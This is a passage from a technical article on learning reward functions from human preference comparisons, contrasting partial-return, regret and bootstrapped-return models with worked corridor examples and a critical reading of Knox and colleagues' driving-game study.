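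Under regret, the same inversion gives A*. To find A*(s, a), compare an optimal segment with one that takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The optimal segment scores 0 and the other scores A*(s, a). But many rewards share the same optimal advantages. Choose any function V that assigns a number to each state, with V = 0 at terminal states, and define

r(s, a) = A*(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

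where E is the average over possible next states. Taking action a and then collecting V(s′) is worth r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], which equals A*(s, a) + V(s). The best action has A* = 0, so the best available total is V(s). This makes V the optimal value function for the new reward, provided that γ is below 1 or that wandering forever always costs something. Subtracting V(s) leaves A*(s, a), so every regret is the same as before.

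In the corridor, A* is 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left. These rewards all produce it:

| Reward for a step right | Reward for a step left | Optimal value V(s) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −(5 − s) |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 5 − s |
| −5 | 3 | −5(5 − s) |

In each row the two rewards add up to −2, which is the total reward for going one way and coming back. Regret determines this sum but not how it splits between the directions. The people in the table want quite different things. For example, one dislikes every step equally, while another enjoys walking left but would need to walk right again to get out. If they all judge by regret, their choices are indistinguishable.

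Moving from one row to another is potential shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current one. Without the condition at terminal states, shaping could add an arbitrary reward or penalty for finishing, because nothing follows the end of the task. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) imposes the same condition in tasks with a fixed number of steps and shows that the added terms have zero advantage under every policy.

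Skalse and colleagues prove that A* determines the reward only up to potential shaping and, when the reward can depend on a random outcome, changes to the rewards for each outcome that keep their average the same. The lottery ticket from earlier gives +9 with probability 0.05 and −1 otherwise, an average of −0.5. A reward of −10 for winning and 0 for losing has the same average, so it gives the same regret for buying the ticket. If someone judges by regret, their comparisons therefore can't show whether they like or hate winning. Someone who judges by partial return would reveal this when comparing a winning clip with a losing one.

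Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from people's behaviour, has the same limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour determines rewards for states and actions only up to a state potential, however much data there is. The theorem assumes that people choose better actions more often, according to a softmax rule. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds that the logarithm of a person's action probabilities is itself one of the rewards that explain the behaviour. Similarly, when people compare trajectories by regret, A* is one of the rewards that explain their choices.

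Partial return loses its advantage when people see only complete episodes from one starting state. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that if transitions are deterministic, the preference models coincide for full trajectories that start and end in the same states. Every complete walk from cell 1 to the exit has four more rightward steps than leftward ones. The walks differ only in how many times the agent doubles back, so comparing their totals again reveals only that each return trip lowers the total by 2.

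### Taking the reward to the mirrored corridor

This ambiguity doesn't matter while the agent stays in the original corridor, because every reward in the table above leads it to the exit. Knox and colleagues show that using the exact A* as a reward preserves the optimal policies in the same task, and that the agent can skip planning and take the action with the highest A*.

That shortcut fails in the mirrored corridor, where the exit is at cell 0 and cell 5 is a dead end. The agent walks right to cell 5, has to step back to cell 4, and then walks right again, so it never reaches the exit.

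Using A* as a reward and planning again may or may not fix this, depending on the value the learner gives the step from cell 5 back to cell 4. The comparisons contain no information about this step, because the original task ended at cell 5. If the learner's table has a 0 for it, the agent can move back and forth between cells 4 and 5 for a total reward of 0, while walking from cell 3 to the exit gives a total of −6, so the agent will avoid the exit.

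A learner that generalizes by direction would assign the missing step a reward of −2, like other leftward steps. Each round trip then yields −2, so without discounting, shuttling forever accumulates unlimited negative reward and the agent walks to the exit. With discounting, the agent may again fail to exit. With γ = 0.8, the return from cell 3 is about −3.6 for shuttling forever and about −4.9 for walking to the exit, so the agent keeps shuttling. This could happen in practice, since Knox and colleagues observe that deep reinforcement learning often needs a discount factor below the task's true one.

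The original reward of −1 per step is safer. If the learner also gives −1 to the missing step, the agent walks to the exit with any discount factor. If the segments differ in length, comparisons by partial return can recover this reward, but they too leave the reward for the step out of cell 5 undetermined, so the learner has to assume that it resembles the others.

If the judge uses regret, comparisons from both corridors reveal more about the reward than comparisons from one. Suppose one reward has to explain the choices in both places, with optimal values recalculated for each exit. The mirrored corridor supplies the missing information about cell 5, and every return trip, including the one between cells 4 and 5, must now have a total reward of −2. Without discounting, that is enough to find either exit, although the rewards for the two directions remain undetermined. *Dynamic Discrete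 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more generally that, when rewards are inferred from behaviour, data from environments with sufficiently different transitions (linearly independent transition matrices) can guarantee transfer even when they don't fully identify the reward.

Random outcomes allow worse errors. If the lottery's chance of winning rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the original rewards of +9 and −1 average 4, so the agent should buy a ticket. But the rewards of −10 and 0, which explained the same regret data, average −5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities change, an indistinguishable reward can give that action any average value in the new environment. This failure disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and action, although the ambiguity from potential shaping remains. The restriction may also be wrong, as it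 would be in the lottery, where it would give buying a ticket a reward of −0.5 at any odds.

### What memory costs

A history-dependent reward has many more values to determine than a memoryless one. In the corridor, a memoryless reward has nine values, one for each available move. If the reward for a step can depend on all the earlier steps in the segment, every walk needs its own value. There are 15 two-step walks and 1,215 ten-step walks.

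Unrestricted memory also means that choices that follow a segment score cannot refute the assumption. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that any score for a whole trajectory can be written as a sum of step rewards that depend on everything so far. The reward for each step is the score after the step minus the score before it. Applied to segments, this construction can turn a person's regret into a history-dependent reward that fits every comparison.

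The comparisons determine a history-dependent reward only for the histories they cover. In the example with a penalty for repeated leftward steps, two-step segments can reveal that the penalty for the second step left is 5, but not what the penalty for a third would be. To learn that, a learner has to see longer segments or assume a rule, such as the same penalty for every leftward step after the first. Segments from the middle of a task also leave out whatever happened before they began, which may matter if the reward depends on a long history.

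Even for histories that the comparisons cover, comparing equal-length segments may determine only their total rewards. For example, adding 1 to the reward for a first step and subtracting 1 from the reward for every possible second step after it leaves all two-step totals unchanged. This is potential shaping with a history-dependent potential. Skalse and colleagues expect such shaping to add ambiguity when rewards can depend on history.

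The policy may need memory as well. Suppose each step in the original corridor has a reward of −1 and the first visit to cell 0 adds 10. An agent in cell 1 that has not yet visited cell 0 should go left and then walk to the exit, for a total of 4, because going straight to the exit gives −4. After the visit, an agent in cell 1 should go right. A policy based on the cell alone can't produce both actions, but adding one bit to the state to record whether the agent has visited cell 0 is enough.

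The results in the table below hold when comparisons are unlimited and the learner uses the correct preference model. The regret results also require that the person knows the true optimal values. If the noise is logistic but its amount is unknown, the learner recovers the same quantities up to a single positive scale factor.

| Assumption about the choices | What the comparisons determine | What they leave open |
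|---|---|---|
| Partial return, no noise | The order of segment totals | The sizes of rewards, and in some tasks the optimal policy |
| Partial return, logistic noise, one-step segments | The reward up to a constant | The constant, which matters if episodes vary in length, and the discount factor |
| Partial return, logistic noise, segments of different lengths, known discount factor | The reward for every possible step | Rewards for steps that can't occur in the task |
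| Regret, no noise | The optimal actions and the order of segments by regret | The sizes of mistakes in some tasks, and the reward behind them |
| Regret, logistic noise | A*, and with it the optimal actions | The state values V, and how reward divides among random outcomes |
| Partial return with unrestricted memory, logistic noise, segments of equal length | Differences between the totals of the segments compared | Rewards after histories not covered, and how each total divides among steps |

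## Which future does the person have in mind, and what if it is wrong?

Comparisons based on regret reveal the optimal actions only if the person already knows the environment and the best way to act in it. Marklund and Van Roy object that this is often unrealistic, since people build AI systems partly to help with decisions they can't make well themselves. A person can be wrong about where a segment leads and about how the agent will behave after it ends.

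### A false belief about the map

In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. Path A takes one step to the left edge, and path B takes two steps towards the treasure on the right. A has the higher partial return because it has fewer steps. Someone who knows that the left edge is a dead end will prefer B. But someone will prefer A if they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

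In one version of the corridor, the treasure is at the exit in cell 5 and the robot starts in cell 1, so path A ends in cell 0 and path B ends in cell 3. On the true map, A has a regret of 2 and B has none, so a person who knows the map picks B with probability 0.88. If the person instead thinks that a step left from cell 0 leads straight to the treasure, the regrets swap under that belief and the person picks A with probability 0.88.

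Suppose a learner assumes regret, has the dead end in its model and assumes that the person knows about it too. It can explain why going left was a good move only by inferring a reward on the left large enough to outweigh the detour, but the person has no such reward in mind. Suppose the robot can also push against the wall in cell 0, which leaves it where it is. A person who believes in the wrap-around and judges by regret gives that push a score of 0 and the step away from the wall a score of −2. If the learner uses these scores as rewards, the robot pushes against the wall forever.

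### Fitting the person's expectations along with the reward

To correct this, Marklund and Van Roy assume bootstrapped return instead. They fit both the reward r and the person's expectations V to the choices, without assuming that V is correct.

A learner can separate rewards from the person's expectations about the future by first comparing segments that end in the same state. For example, the walks 1→2→3 and 2→3 both end in cell 3, so V(3), the value the person expects from there on, is the same for both. The learner can therefore infer the reward for stepping from 1 to 2 from how often the person chooses each walk, whatever the person believes about cell 3. Once the learner knows the rewards, it can compare segments with different ends to infer how the person's expectations vary from state to state.

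Marklund and Van Roy prove a more general result that doesn't depend on logistic noise. It links preferences between segments to preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over endless futures. They need two axioms:

- **Reward representation.** Some reward function on states and actions ranks the lotteries as the person does, by expected total reward as the discount factor approaches 1.
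- **Alignment.** The person imagines some policy and some transition probabilities, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that starts with that segment and continues as imagined. The long-run behaviour of this imagined future must not depend on where it starts.

By the Alignment Theorem, some pair (r, V) then reproduces the person's preferences between segments, and r ranks the lotteries correctly in every such pair. This holds however wrong the imagined policy and transitions are.

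The axioms are still strong assumptions. The proof compares segments that share an end state but lets any state follow any other, so it requires the judge to have preferences over sequences that the environment may never produce. The second axiom also rules out a judge who makes allowances for a bad start. A lottery includes everything from the first step on, so a robot that acts perfectly from a hopeless start gets no credit for it.

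To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. Both assign a reward of 1 to that corner and 0 to every other cell, but one believes that the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the other side. Each person compared random segments of length 3. The learner recovered the same reward from both, and needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about eight times the size of the human delivery dataset, even though the grid has only 25 cells and the reward depends only on the cell.

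Those 15,000 choices came from pairs that ended in different states. Multiplying the first person's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably. Learning was faster with pairs that shared an end state, because V cancels in those pairs, and the speedup was greatest when the estimates were large. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* makes a similar choice by comparing full trajectories, even though this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve the credit.

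The simulated people chose by bootstrapped return, the same model the learner assumed, so the experiment can't show whether real people choose this way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left bootstrapped return out of their human experiments.

### What happens when the assumption is wrong

Marklund and Van Roy also ask whether each learner, given unlimited choices, ends up with a reward that serves the person. In the two regret rows, the learner knows the true transition probabilities and the agent stays in the same environment.

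| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can also fit preferences based on partial return, by setting V to zero everywhere. A learner that assumes partial return cannot always fit preferences based on bootstrapped return. Suppose action a earns 0 and action b earns 0.5, but a's clip happens to end in a state worth 1 to the person and b's clip in a state worth −1. The person picks a with probability 0.82. A learner that assumes partial return and sees this pair often enough will rank a above b, even if the person values the states accurately.

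Learning also fails, for a different reason, if the learner assumes regret when people use partial return. In Marklund and Van Roy's two-state example, staying in the good state gives slightly less reward than leaving it, and every action in the bad state gives a reward of −1. One-step comparisons by partial return therefore slightly favour leaving. The learner assumes this preference takes all future reward into account, so it sends the agent to the bad state.

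The third row limits the case for bootstrapped return. Regret depends on the person's false map at every action in the segment, so a free value for the end state can't correct for the error. The method therefore separates goals from false beliefs only if people judge by bootstrapped return.

### When both segments start in the same state

Even then, the separation depends on which pairs the person sees. Take any function φ that gives a number to each state, with φ = 0 at the exit, and change the reward and the expectations together:

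r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + φ(s) − φ(s′) and V′(s) = V(s) + φ(s)

Over a segment, the intermediate terms cancel and so do the two at the end state:

Σ r′ₜ + V′(sₙ) = Σ rₜ + V(sₙ) + φ(s₀)

Moving a potential φ between the reward and the value function affects predicted choices only through φ(s₀), which cancels when both segments start in the same state. The learner can therefore detect the change only from pairs that start in different states. Without such pairs, no amount of data lets it distinguish what the person wants from what the person expects.

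In the corridor, φ(s) = 5 − s converts one person's rewards and expectations into another's. The first person dislikes every step equally (−1) and knows where the exit is. The second scores rightward steps 0 and leftward steps −2, and expects no reward after the clip. From cell 2, both choose a step right over a step left with probability 0.88, and they also have the same choice probabilities for every other pair with a shared start. But when comparing 1→2→3 with 3→2→1, the first person picks the rightward walk with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.98.

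The two paths in the treasure grid also start in the same cell, so that comparison alone can't show whether the person has a false belief about the map or simply likes the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's simulations avoid this problem by drawing the starting cells at random.

As under regret, this confusion causes problems in the mirrored corridor but not in the original. A learner with a more restricted reward can err even if the map doesn't change. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* considers one-step pairs from a shared start, with a reward that depends only on the state. The current state's reward cancels, so the choices depend only on the values of the next states. A learner that assumes partial return then mistakes the person's value function, plus a constant, for the reward. In the paper's three-state example, the resulting agent performs as badly as possible because it stays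 in a low-reward state that is useful only for reaching another state.

In practice, the trajectories being compared often start from the same state. *SP3O* lists several segment methods that require this, and notes that direct preference optimization, which trains a policy without a separate reward model, was designed for complete trajectories from the same state. When trajectories are complete, the person has no future left to anticipate, and the remaining question is how the total reward is divided among the steps.

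Pairs of segments with different starts help resolve the ambiguity only because bootstrapped return ignores the start. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a free function U(s₀) to the model so that it also covers change in expected return. Subtracting φ from U then cancels the leftover φ(s₀), and the ambiguity comes back for every pair, including those with different starts. This matters because the fit by Knox and colleagues suggested that people give the start some weight.

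### Whose policy continues the segment?

A person with a perfect map still has to guess what the agent will do after the clip. Regret and change in expected return assume that it will act optimally. SP3O assumes instead that viewers expect the agent to continue the behaviour they are watching, on the grounds that they may not know the best policy but can extrapolate what they see. The viewer's estimate of the agent's future return may be off by a bounded amount, and the score multiplies that estimate by the discount weight of the last step. This weight shrinks as clips get longer, so the error matters less in longer clips. With γ = 0.9, the weight is about 0.14 for a 20-step clip. The paper's robot experiments simulate the viewer and use the rewards the agent actually collected after the clip as the estimate.

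Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge by what they believe the agent will be capable of after training. Write Vπ and Qπ for expected returns when the agent follows an imagined policy π instead of the best one. The segment statistic is then

f(σ) = Σ [Qπ(sₜ, aₜ) − Vπ(sₜ)], with later steps discounted if γ is below 1.

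Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes slips. A labeller who judges by regret endorses the cliff road however well the car drives, so a car that can't drive perfectly may go over the edge.

Each term in this sum can be positive, unlike the optimal advantage, because an action may be better than what the person expects of the agent. The proof that regret identifies the optimal policies therefore doesn't apply here. One-step comparisons show which action is best if the agent then follows π, but that action may not be optimal.

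Dandekar and colleagues also ask what a labeller ought to believe. They define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best policy training could produce from the given pairs, under any labelling. If the labeller's estimate Qπ differs from the ideal by δ for one state and action, the trained policy's expected return falls short by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10 when δ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The bound holds because a wrong label reduces the return by up to δ on each visit to the state, and the visits together have a discounted weight of at most 1/(1 − γ). The proof assumes one-step segments, noiseless choices, a separate table entry for every state and training that fits every label. A refined version for errors in several states weights each error by how often the trained agent visits that state.

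They tested the idea in a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent acts at random with some probability, its noise level, and the simulated labeller assumes a noise level that may be wrong. The table gives the average return after training:

| Noise the labeller assumes | Actual noise 0 | Actual noise 0.1 | Actual noise 0.3 | Actual noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
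| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gives the best result in three of the four columns. The exception is an actual noise of 0.1, where the labeller does better by assuming a perfect agent. That assumption makes the result only 0.37 worse at a noise of 0.3 and 1.09 worse at 0.5, while assuming noise in a perfect agent makes it at least 4.4 worse. Overestimating the agent was therefore the safer mistake in this grid, which is a point in favour of labelling by regret.

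The human study used simulated driving. One group first watched a car drive well and overtake safely, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but one car drove faster and made manoeuvres that leave less room for error, such as overtaking on a single-lane road.

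Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of those to leave 46 in each group. They kept only answers given with extreme confidence and averaged them for each person. The three groups differed (p = 0.033), and those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the one who leans more towards caution. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

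Expectations about the car are a plausible cause, because participants who saw the crash also described its skills less favourably, according to GPT-4's ratings of their descriptions. But the crash may also have made people care more about safety, which would be a change in their reward. The study can't exclude this, and it didn't test whether the belief-based model predicts individual choices better than regret does.

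Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, bring in the agent's policy in another way. They measure how far the policy π that produced the segment falls short of the best one:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Qπ(sₜ, aₜ)]

Suppose that a walker in the corridor always moves right, except that in cell 4 it turns back half the time. This adds two steps to its expected journey. The segment 1→2→3 then has a regret of 4, compared with 0 under the usual definition, although both moves in it are correct. The later mistake costs 2 and counts once for each step. Under the belief-based model, someone who expects this walker's behaviour still gives the segment a score of 0, because neither step is better or worse than expected. (Cho and colleagues also add a bonus for random behaviour to all values, which this example leaves out.)

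Cho and colleagues are concerned with data from a mixture of good and bad policies. If a novice reaches a promising state and then wastes it, a learner that treats every segment as expert behaviour will attribute the poor outcome to chance in the environment. Labelling each segment with the policy that produced it prevents this error. They prove that, with the bonus included, the gap between Q* and Qπ equals a scaled measure of how much π diverges from the best policy in the states it goes on to visit. The learner can therefore compute regret without first estimating a reward.

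The researchers compared their method with contrastive preference learning, which uses the optimal advantage, on six simulated robot-arm tasks with four datasets each. Their method had the higher success rate in 22 of the 24 combinations. The gap was widest in bin picking on one of the mixed-quality datasets, where their method succeeded 83.8% of the time and contrastive preference learning 18.0%. Their method beat one that first learns a reward function in only 14 of the 24 combinations, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms other methods is too strong. When the researchers replaced the true policy labels with the assumption that each segment came from a policy certain to take the observed actions, performance dropped slightly on uniform data and substantially on mixed data.

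A program generated the labels in these experiments from estimated regret, so the results apply to learners and don't show how people judge. A person watching a clip isn't told the agent's policy and can only infer it from what the agent does.

### Expectations that change while watching

That inference can make choices depend on history even when the reward is Markov. Suppose a viewer of the corridor gives a reward of −1 per step and judges by bootstrapped return. The viewer considers two kinds of robot equally likely: one that always walks right, and one that picks a direction at random at each step. From cell 3, the first kind needs 2 more steps and the second needs 16 on average.

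After seeing 1→2→3, the viewer assigns probability 0.8 to the robot being competent, because a random one would make those two moves only a quarter of the time. The expected future return from cell 3 is therefore −4.8, and the segment scores −6.8. If the clip then continues with a loop, 3→2→3, the viewer knows that the robot is random, because only a random robot would step left. The expected future return drops to −16 and the score to −20. A second loop adds no information about the robot and lowers the score only to −22.

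| Segment | Reward in the clip | Expected future return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2→3 | −2 | −4.8 | −6.8 |
| With one loop added | −4 | −16 | −20 |
| With two loops added | −6 | −16 | −22 |

The penalty is 13.2 for the first loop and 2 for the second. Any memoryless per-step score gives both loops the same total, since they contain the same steps. The person minds every step equally and has changed their view of the robot, but a model with memory can fit the difference as a heavy penalty for the first step left. Someone reading that model might wrongly conclude that the person can't forgive a first mistake.

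Beliefs about the environment can change in the same way, and Marklund and Van Roy mention this as a possible extension of their model. In the treasure grid, a person who sees the robot bump into the left wall should stop expecting it to reappear on the right, and will then judge the rest of the clip by this new belief. How much expectations shift within a single clip is still unknown, because Dandekar and colleagues changed them with a separate video shown before the comparisons.

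## How well did regret predict human choices when it was first tested?

Knox and colleagues proposed regret in 2022 and tested it on people in the same work, which appeared in its final form in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They taught people the rewards of a small driving game and asked them to compare short clips of it. Regret predicted their answers modestly better than partial return did. Another formula, which gives the start of a clip less weight than regret does, predicted them even better.

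### The delivery task

In the game, a van moves one cell at a time in four directions on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the reward and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either event ends the task. Each move that doesn't end the task subtracts 1 on white road and 2 on brick. Entering a cell with a coin adds 1, and entering one with a roadblock subtracts 1. The van can collect the same coin repeatedly, but at best the coin cancels the penalty for the move. If the van tries to drive into a house or off the map, it stays where it is and receives the penalty for the road surface under it. From every cell, the best plan ends at the destination.

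This reward is Markov, so if people who had learned it chose in ways that partial return couldn't predict, history-dependent reward could not be the cause. The outcome of every move is also certain, so the study can't show whether people judged the van's decisions or their results.

Knox and colleagues wanted subjects to spot bad driving easily but struggle to find the best route from most cells. Hatgis-Kessell, one of the study's two lead authors, explains in the thesis *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions* that this design deliberately violates regret's assumption that a judge can always recognize optimal behaviour. The task therefore favoured partial return, which only requires a judge to add up the rewards in a clip.

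### Teaching the reward in dollars

The subjects came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They had to be in the United States, have completed at least 100 jobs and have an approval rating of at least 99%. The instructions described each reward as a gain or loss in dollars and the goal as the best financial outcome for the van. Between instructions, subjects drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and finished with two runs on the actual map. The researchers paid each subject $5 and aimed for $15 an hour, which implies a session of about 20 minutes.

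Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. They could choose the left segment, the right one, "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded "can't tell" answers and counted "same" as half a choice for each segment.

They collected data from 143 people and excluded 58 who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules and 35 who had at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 made 1,812 choices about 1,245 different pairs of segments.

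Excluding people who chose collisions doesn't obviously favour either model, since a loss of 50 looks bad under both. The quiz may have slightly favoured forward-looking subjects, because two of its seven questions asked whether hitting a roadblock or entering the brick area is ever a good choice. The right answer is yes, since a small loss now can avoid a larger one later. But someone who missed both could still pass with 5 points.

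The training probably had more influence. People who had just driven whole deliveries for money had practised thinking about how a run would end, and viewers without that practice may judge differently.

### Pairs on which the models disagree

The researchers formed every possible pair of three-move segments, nearly 30 million in total. For each pair, they calculated how much the two segments differed in partial return and in the change in state value, V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀). The partial return model predicts a choice from the first difference alone, while the regret model uses the sum of both. The researchers deliberately sampled many pairs for which the two models predict different choices.

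In an example of such a pair, one van drives three cells along white road, straight towards the destination. Under the game's rewards, its partial return is −3, and it ends in a state worth 3 more than the one it started in, so its regret is 0. The second van moves one cell away from the destination onto a coin, moves back, and then moves onto the coin again. Its rewards are 0, −1 and 0, for a partial return of −1, but it ends in a state worth 1 less than the one it started in, so its regret is 2. Partial return predicts that people will choose the second van with probability 0.88, while regret predicts that they will choose the first van with the same probability.

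In some of the sampled pairs, both segments started in the same cell, and in others they started in different cells. The pairs with different starts were needed to measure how much weight people give to the starting cell.

Sampling this way makes it easier to tell the models apart. On randomly chosen pairs, they would probably agree more often, and the gap between their predictions would be smaller.

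### A second round to help partial return

Knox and colleagues also wanted to infer the rewards from the choices. To evaluate a learned reward, they computed the best policy under it and measured how much true reward that policy collected. On their scale, random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1. With only the first round of choices, the reward learned by assuming regret scored 0.999, and the reward learned by assuming partial return scored −12.7.

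The cause was the constant that partial return can't determine from segments of equal length. Both segments in each first-round pair had the same number of moves before the task ended, so the learner couldn't infer whether an ordinary move costs money or earns it.

The second round added two kinds of pairs. Some compared a segment that ended the task with one that didn't. Others compared segments that ended the task at different times, with any remaining steps worth 0. When the researchers removed only the pairs with segments that ended early, the score for partial return fell back to −12.7, so the learner could not succeed without those pairs.

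This failure is weak evidence of how people judge, because partial return also did worse without early endings in simulations where a program used partial return to make the choices.

The paper reports 1,437 choices from the first round and 311 from the second. The total, 1,748, is 64 (about 3.5%) fewer than the 1,812 in the analysis.

### Does the change in state value matter?

If people judge by partial return, the change in state value should not affect their choices among pairs with the same difference in partial return. Knox and colleagues tested this on pairs where the difference in partial return was −1 or −2. Only these two values had more than 30 choices and included informative pairs where regret favoured one side as well as informative pairs where it favoured the other.

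The difference between two trajectories' changes in state value correlated with people's choices in both groups of pairs, with a Spearman's rank correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). This measure runs from −1 to 1 and shows how consistently one quantity rises with another. A correlation of 0.3 is moderate, but even a perfectly consistent judge would not reach 1, because the answers take only a few values, so many are tied. The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because the test treats all choices as independent even though each subject made about 36 of them.

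People could produce this correlation without calculating optimal values. On plain road, moving one cell closer to the destination raises the optimal value by 1, so someone who likes to see the van get closer would often make the same choices. That preference could reflect a judgement about where the van will end up, or a per-step reward for progress that the person added to the rewards in the instructions. The result is evidence against partial return with the taught rewards, but it doesn't show how people reached their judgements.

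### How well each model predicted the choices

The main comparison covered all 1,812 choices. With the taught rewards held fixed, the researchers fitted one overall scale for partial return and another for regret. They also fitted a more flexible model with a separate weight for each part of regret:

f(σ) = w₁ V*(s₀) + w₂ Σ rₜ + w₃ V*(sₙ)

They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after fitting it to the other nine. The table gives the average log loss on the test parts. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the observed answers.

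| Model | Fitted quantities | Log loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | None | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | Scale | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | Scale | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Free weights | Three weights | 0.548 | 0.58 |

Regret predicts human choices better than partial return does, but no model predicts individual choices very well. Partial return achieves half of the improvement over chance that the free weights achieve, and regret achieves 83%. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" counts as half a choice for each side and so adds at least 0.693 under any of these models.

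Occasional random answers, which Christiano and colleagues had allowed for, don't seem to explain the rest. When Knox and colleagues fitted the rate of random answers to the data, each model's loss stayed the same to three decimal places.

Knox and colleagues didn't fit a model with memory, so we can't tell from these losses whether regret predicts the choices better than a history-dependent reward would. The reward taught to the subjects was Markov, so any dependence on history would have to come from something they added themselves, such as a dislike of vans that double back. In the coin example, that dislike would predict the same choice as regret. Knox and colleagues have released the choices, the code and the interface, so other researchers can fit a model with memory to the same data.

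### Half the usual weight on the start

The free weights show which parts of regret people used. Averaged over the ten fits, they were −0.18 for the start value, 0.34 for partial return and 0.32 for the end value. Dividing by the largest weight makes them comparable with the fixed models:

| Model | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected return (bootstrapped return with correct values) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
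| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to the choices | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

A dollar of expected future reward at the end of a segment affected people's choices almost as much as a dollar collected inside it. This is the study's best evidence that people look ahead. Expected future reward at the start of the segment had only about half the weight that the regret model gives it.

Knox and colleagues point out that the fitted weights are closer to regret than to partial return. But the weights are almost as close to expected return, since −0.53 is nearly halfway between −1 and 0. The published losses don't include the expected-return model, so it is unclear whether that model would have predicted the choices better than regret.

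A weight of one half can change which segment people are predicted to prefer. Suppose two vans each drive three cells along white road, straight towards the destination, one starting 10 cells away and the other 5. Neither makes a mistake, so regret predicts that people will choose each van half the time. The fitted weights (before scaling) predict that they will choose the van that starts closer with probability 0.67.

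Now suppose a van starts 4 cells away and goes forward, back and forward again. It wastes two moves and has a regret of 2. Under the fitted weights, it still has a 0.55 probability of being chosen over the van that drives straight from 10 cells away, which has no regret. The proof that regret reveals the optimal policies therefore doesn't cover people whose choices follow these weights.

The problem is smaller when both segments start in the same cell, because the start value cancels. The remaining weights, 1.0 and 0.94, are close to those of regret. People's choices therefore differ from regret's predictions mostly when one van starts in a better position than the other.

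The average weight of one half could mean that each person gives the starting position's value half weight, or that some people judge by regret while others ignore the start. People might also misjudge how much the starting position is worth, which would tend to reduce its weight. But poor estimates alone should have reduced the weight of the end value too, unless people judge the end of a segment more accurately than the start. An average over all subjects can't separate these possibilities, and Knox and colleagues give no margins of error for the weights.

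If the subjects really gave half weight to the start, a model with memory could fit their choices better than any memoryless score, as with the two loops in the corridor.

### Learning the rewards back

Knox and colleagues tested whether a better preference model leads to better behaviour by estimating the true rewards from the human choices alone. They estimated six weights, one for each feature of a move, under either partial return or regret.

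Learning a reward function is harder with regret because every candidate reward has its own optimal values, and recomputing them at each step of learning is slow. The researchers approximated them instead. They collected optimal policies for 70 randomly chosen reward functions, excluding any policy that was also optimal under the true reward so that the learner would not have it from the start. For each policy, they calculated the expected total of each feature from each state. These totals are called successor features. Multiplying them by a candidate reward's weights gives each policy's value under that reward, and the highest of these values serves as an estimate of V*.

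The researchers then randomly divided the 1,812 choices into equal parts and learned a separate reward from each. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9.

| Number of parts | Choices in each | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 18 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.076 |
| 50 | About 36 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.003 |
| 20 | About 91 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.007 |
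| 10 | About 181 | Both always near-optimal; regret scores higher in 7 of 10 | 0.028 |
| 5 | About 362 | Both always near-optimal; regret scores higher in all 5 | 0.043 |

With half or all of the data, both models were again near-optimal and regret scored slightly higher. The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two scores from each part. With only five pairs of scores, the exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.0625. The reported 0.043 matches a normal approximation, which is unreliable for so few pairs.

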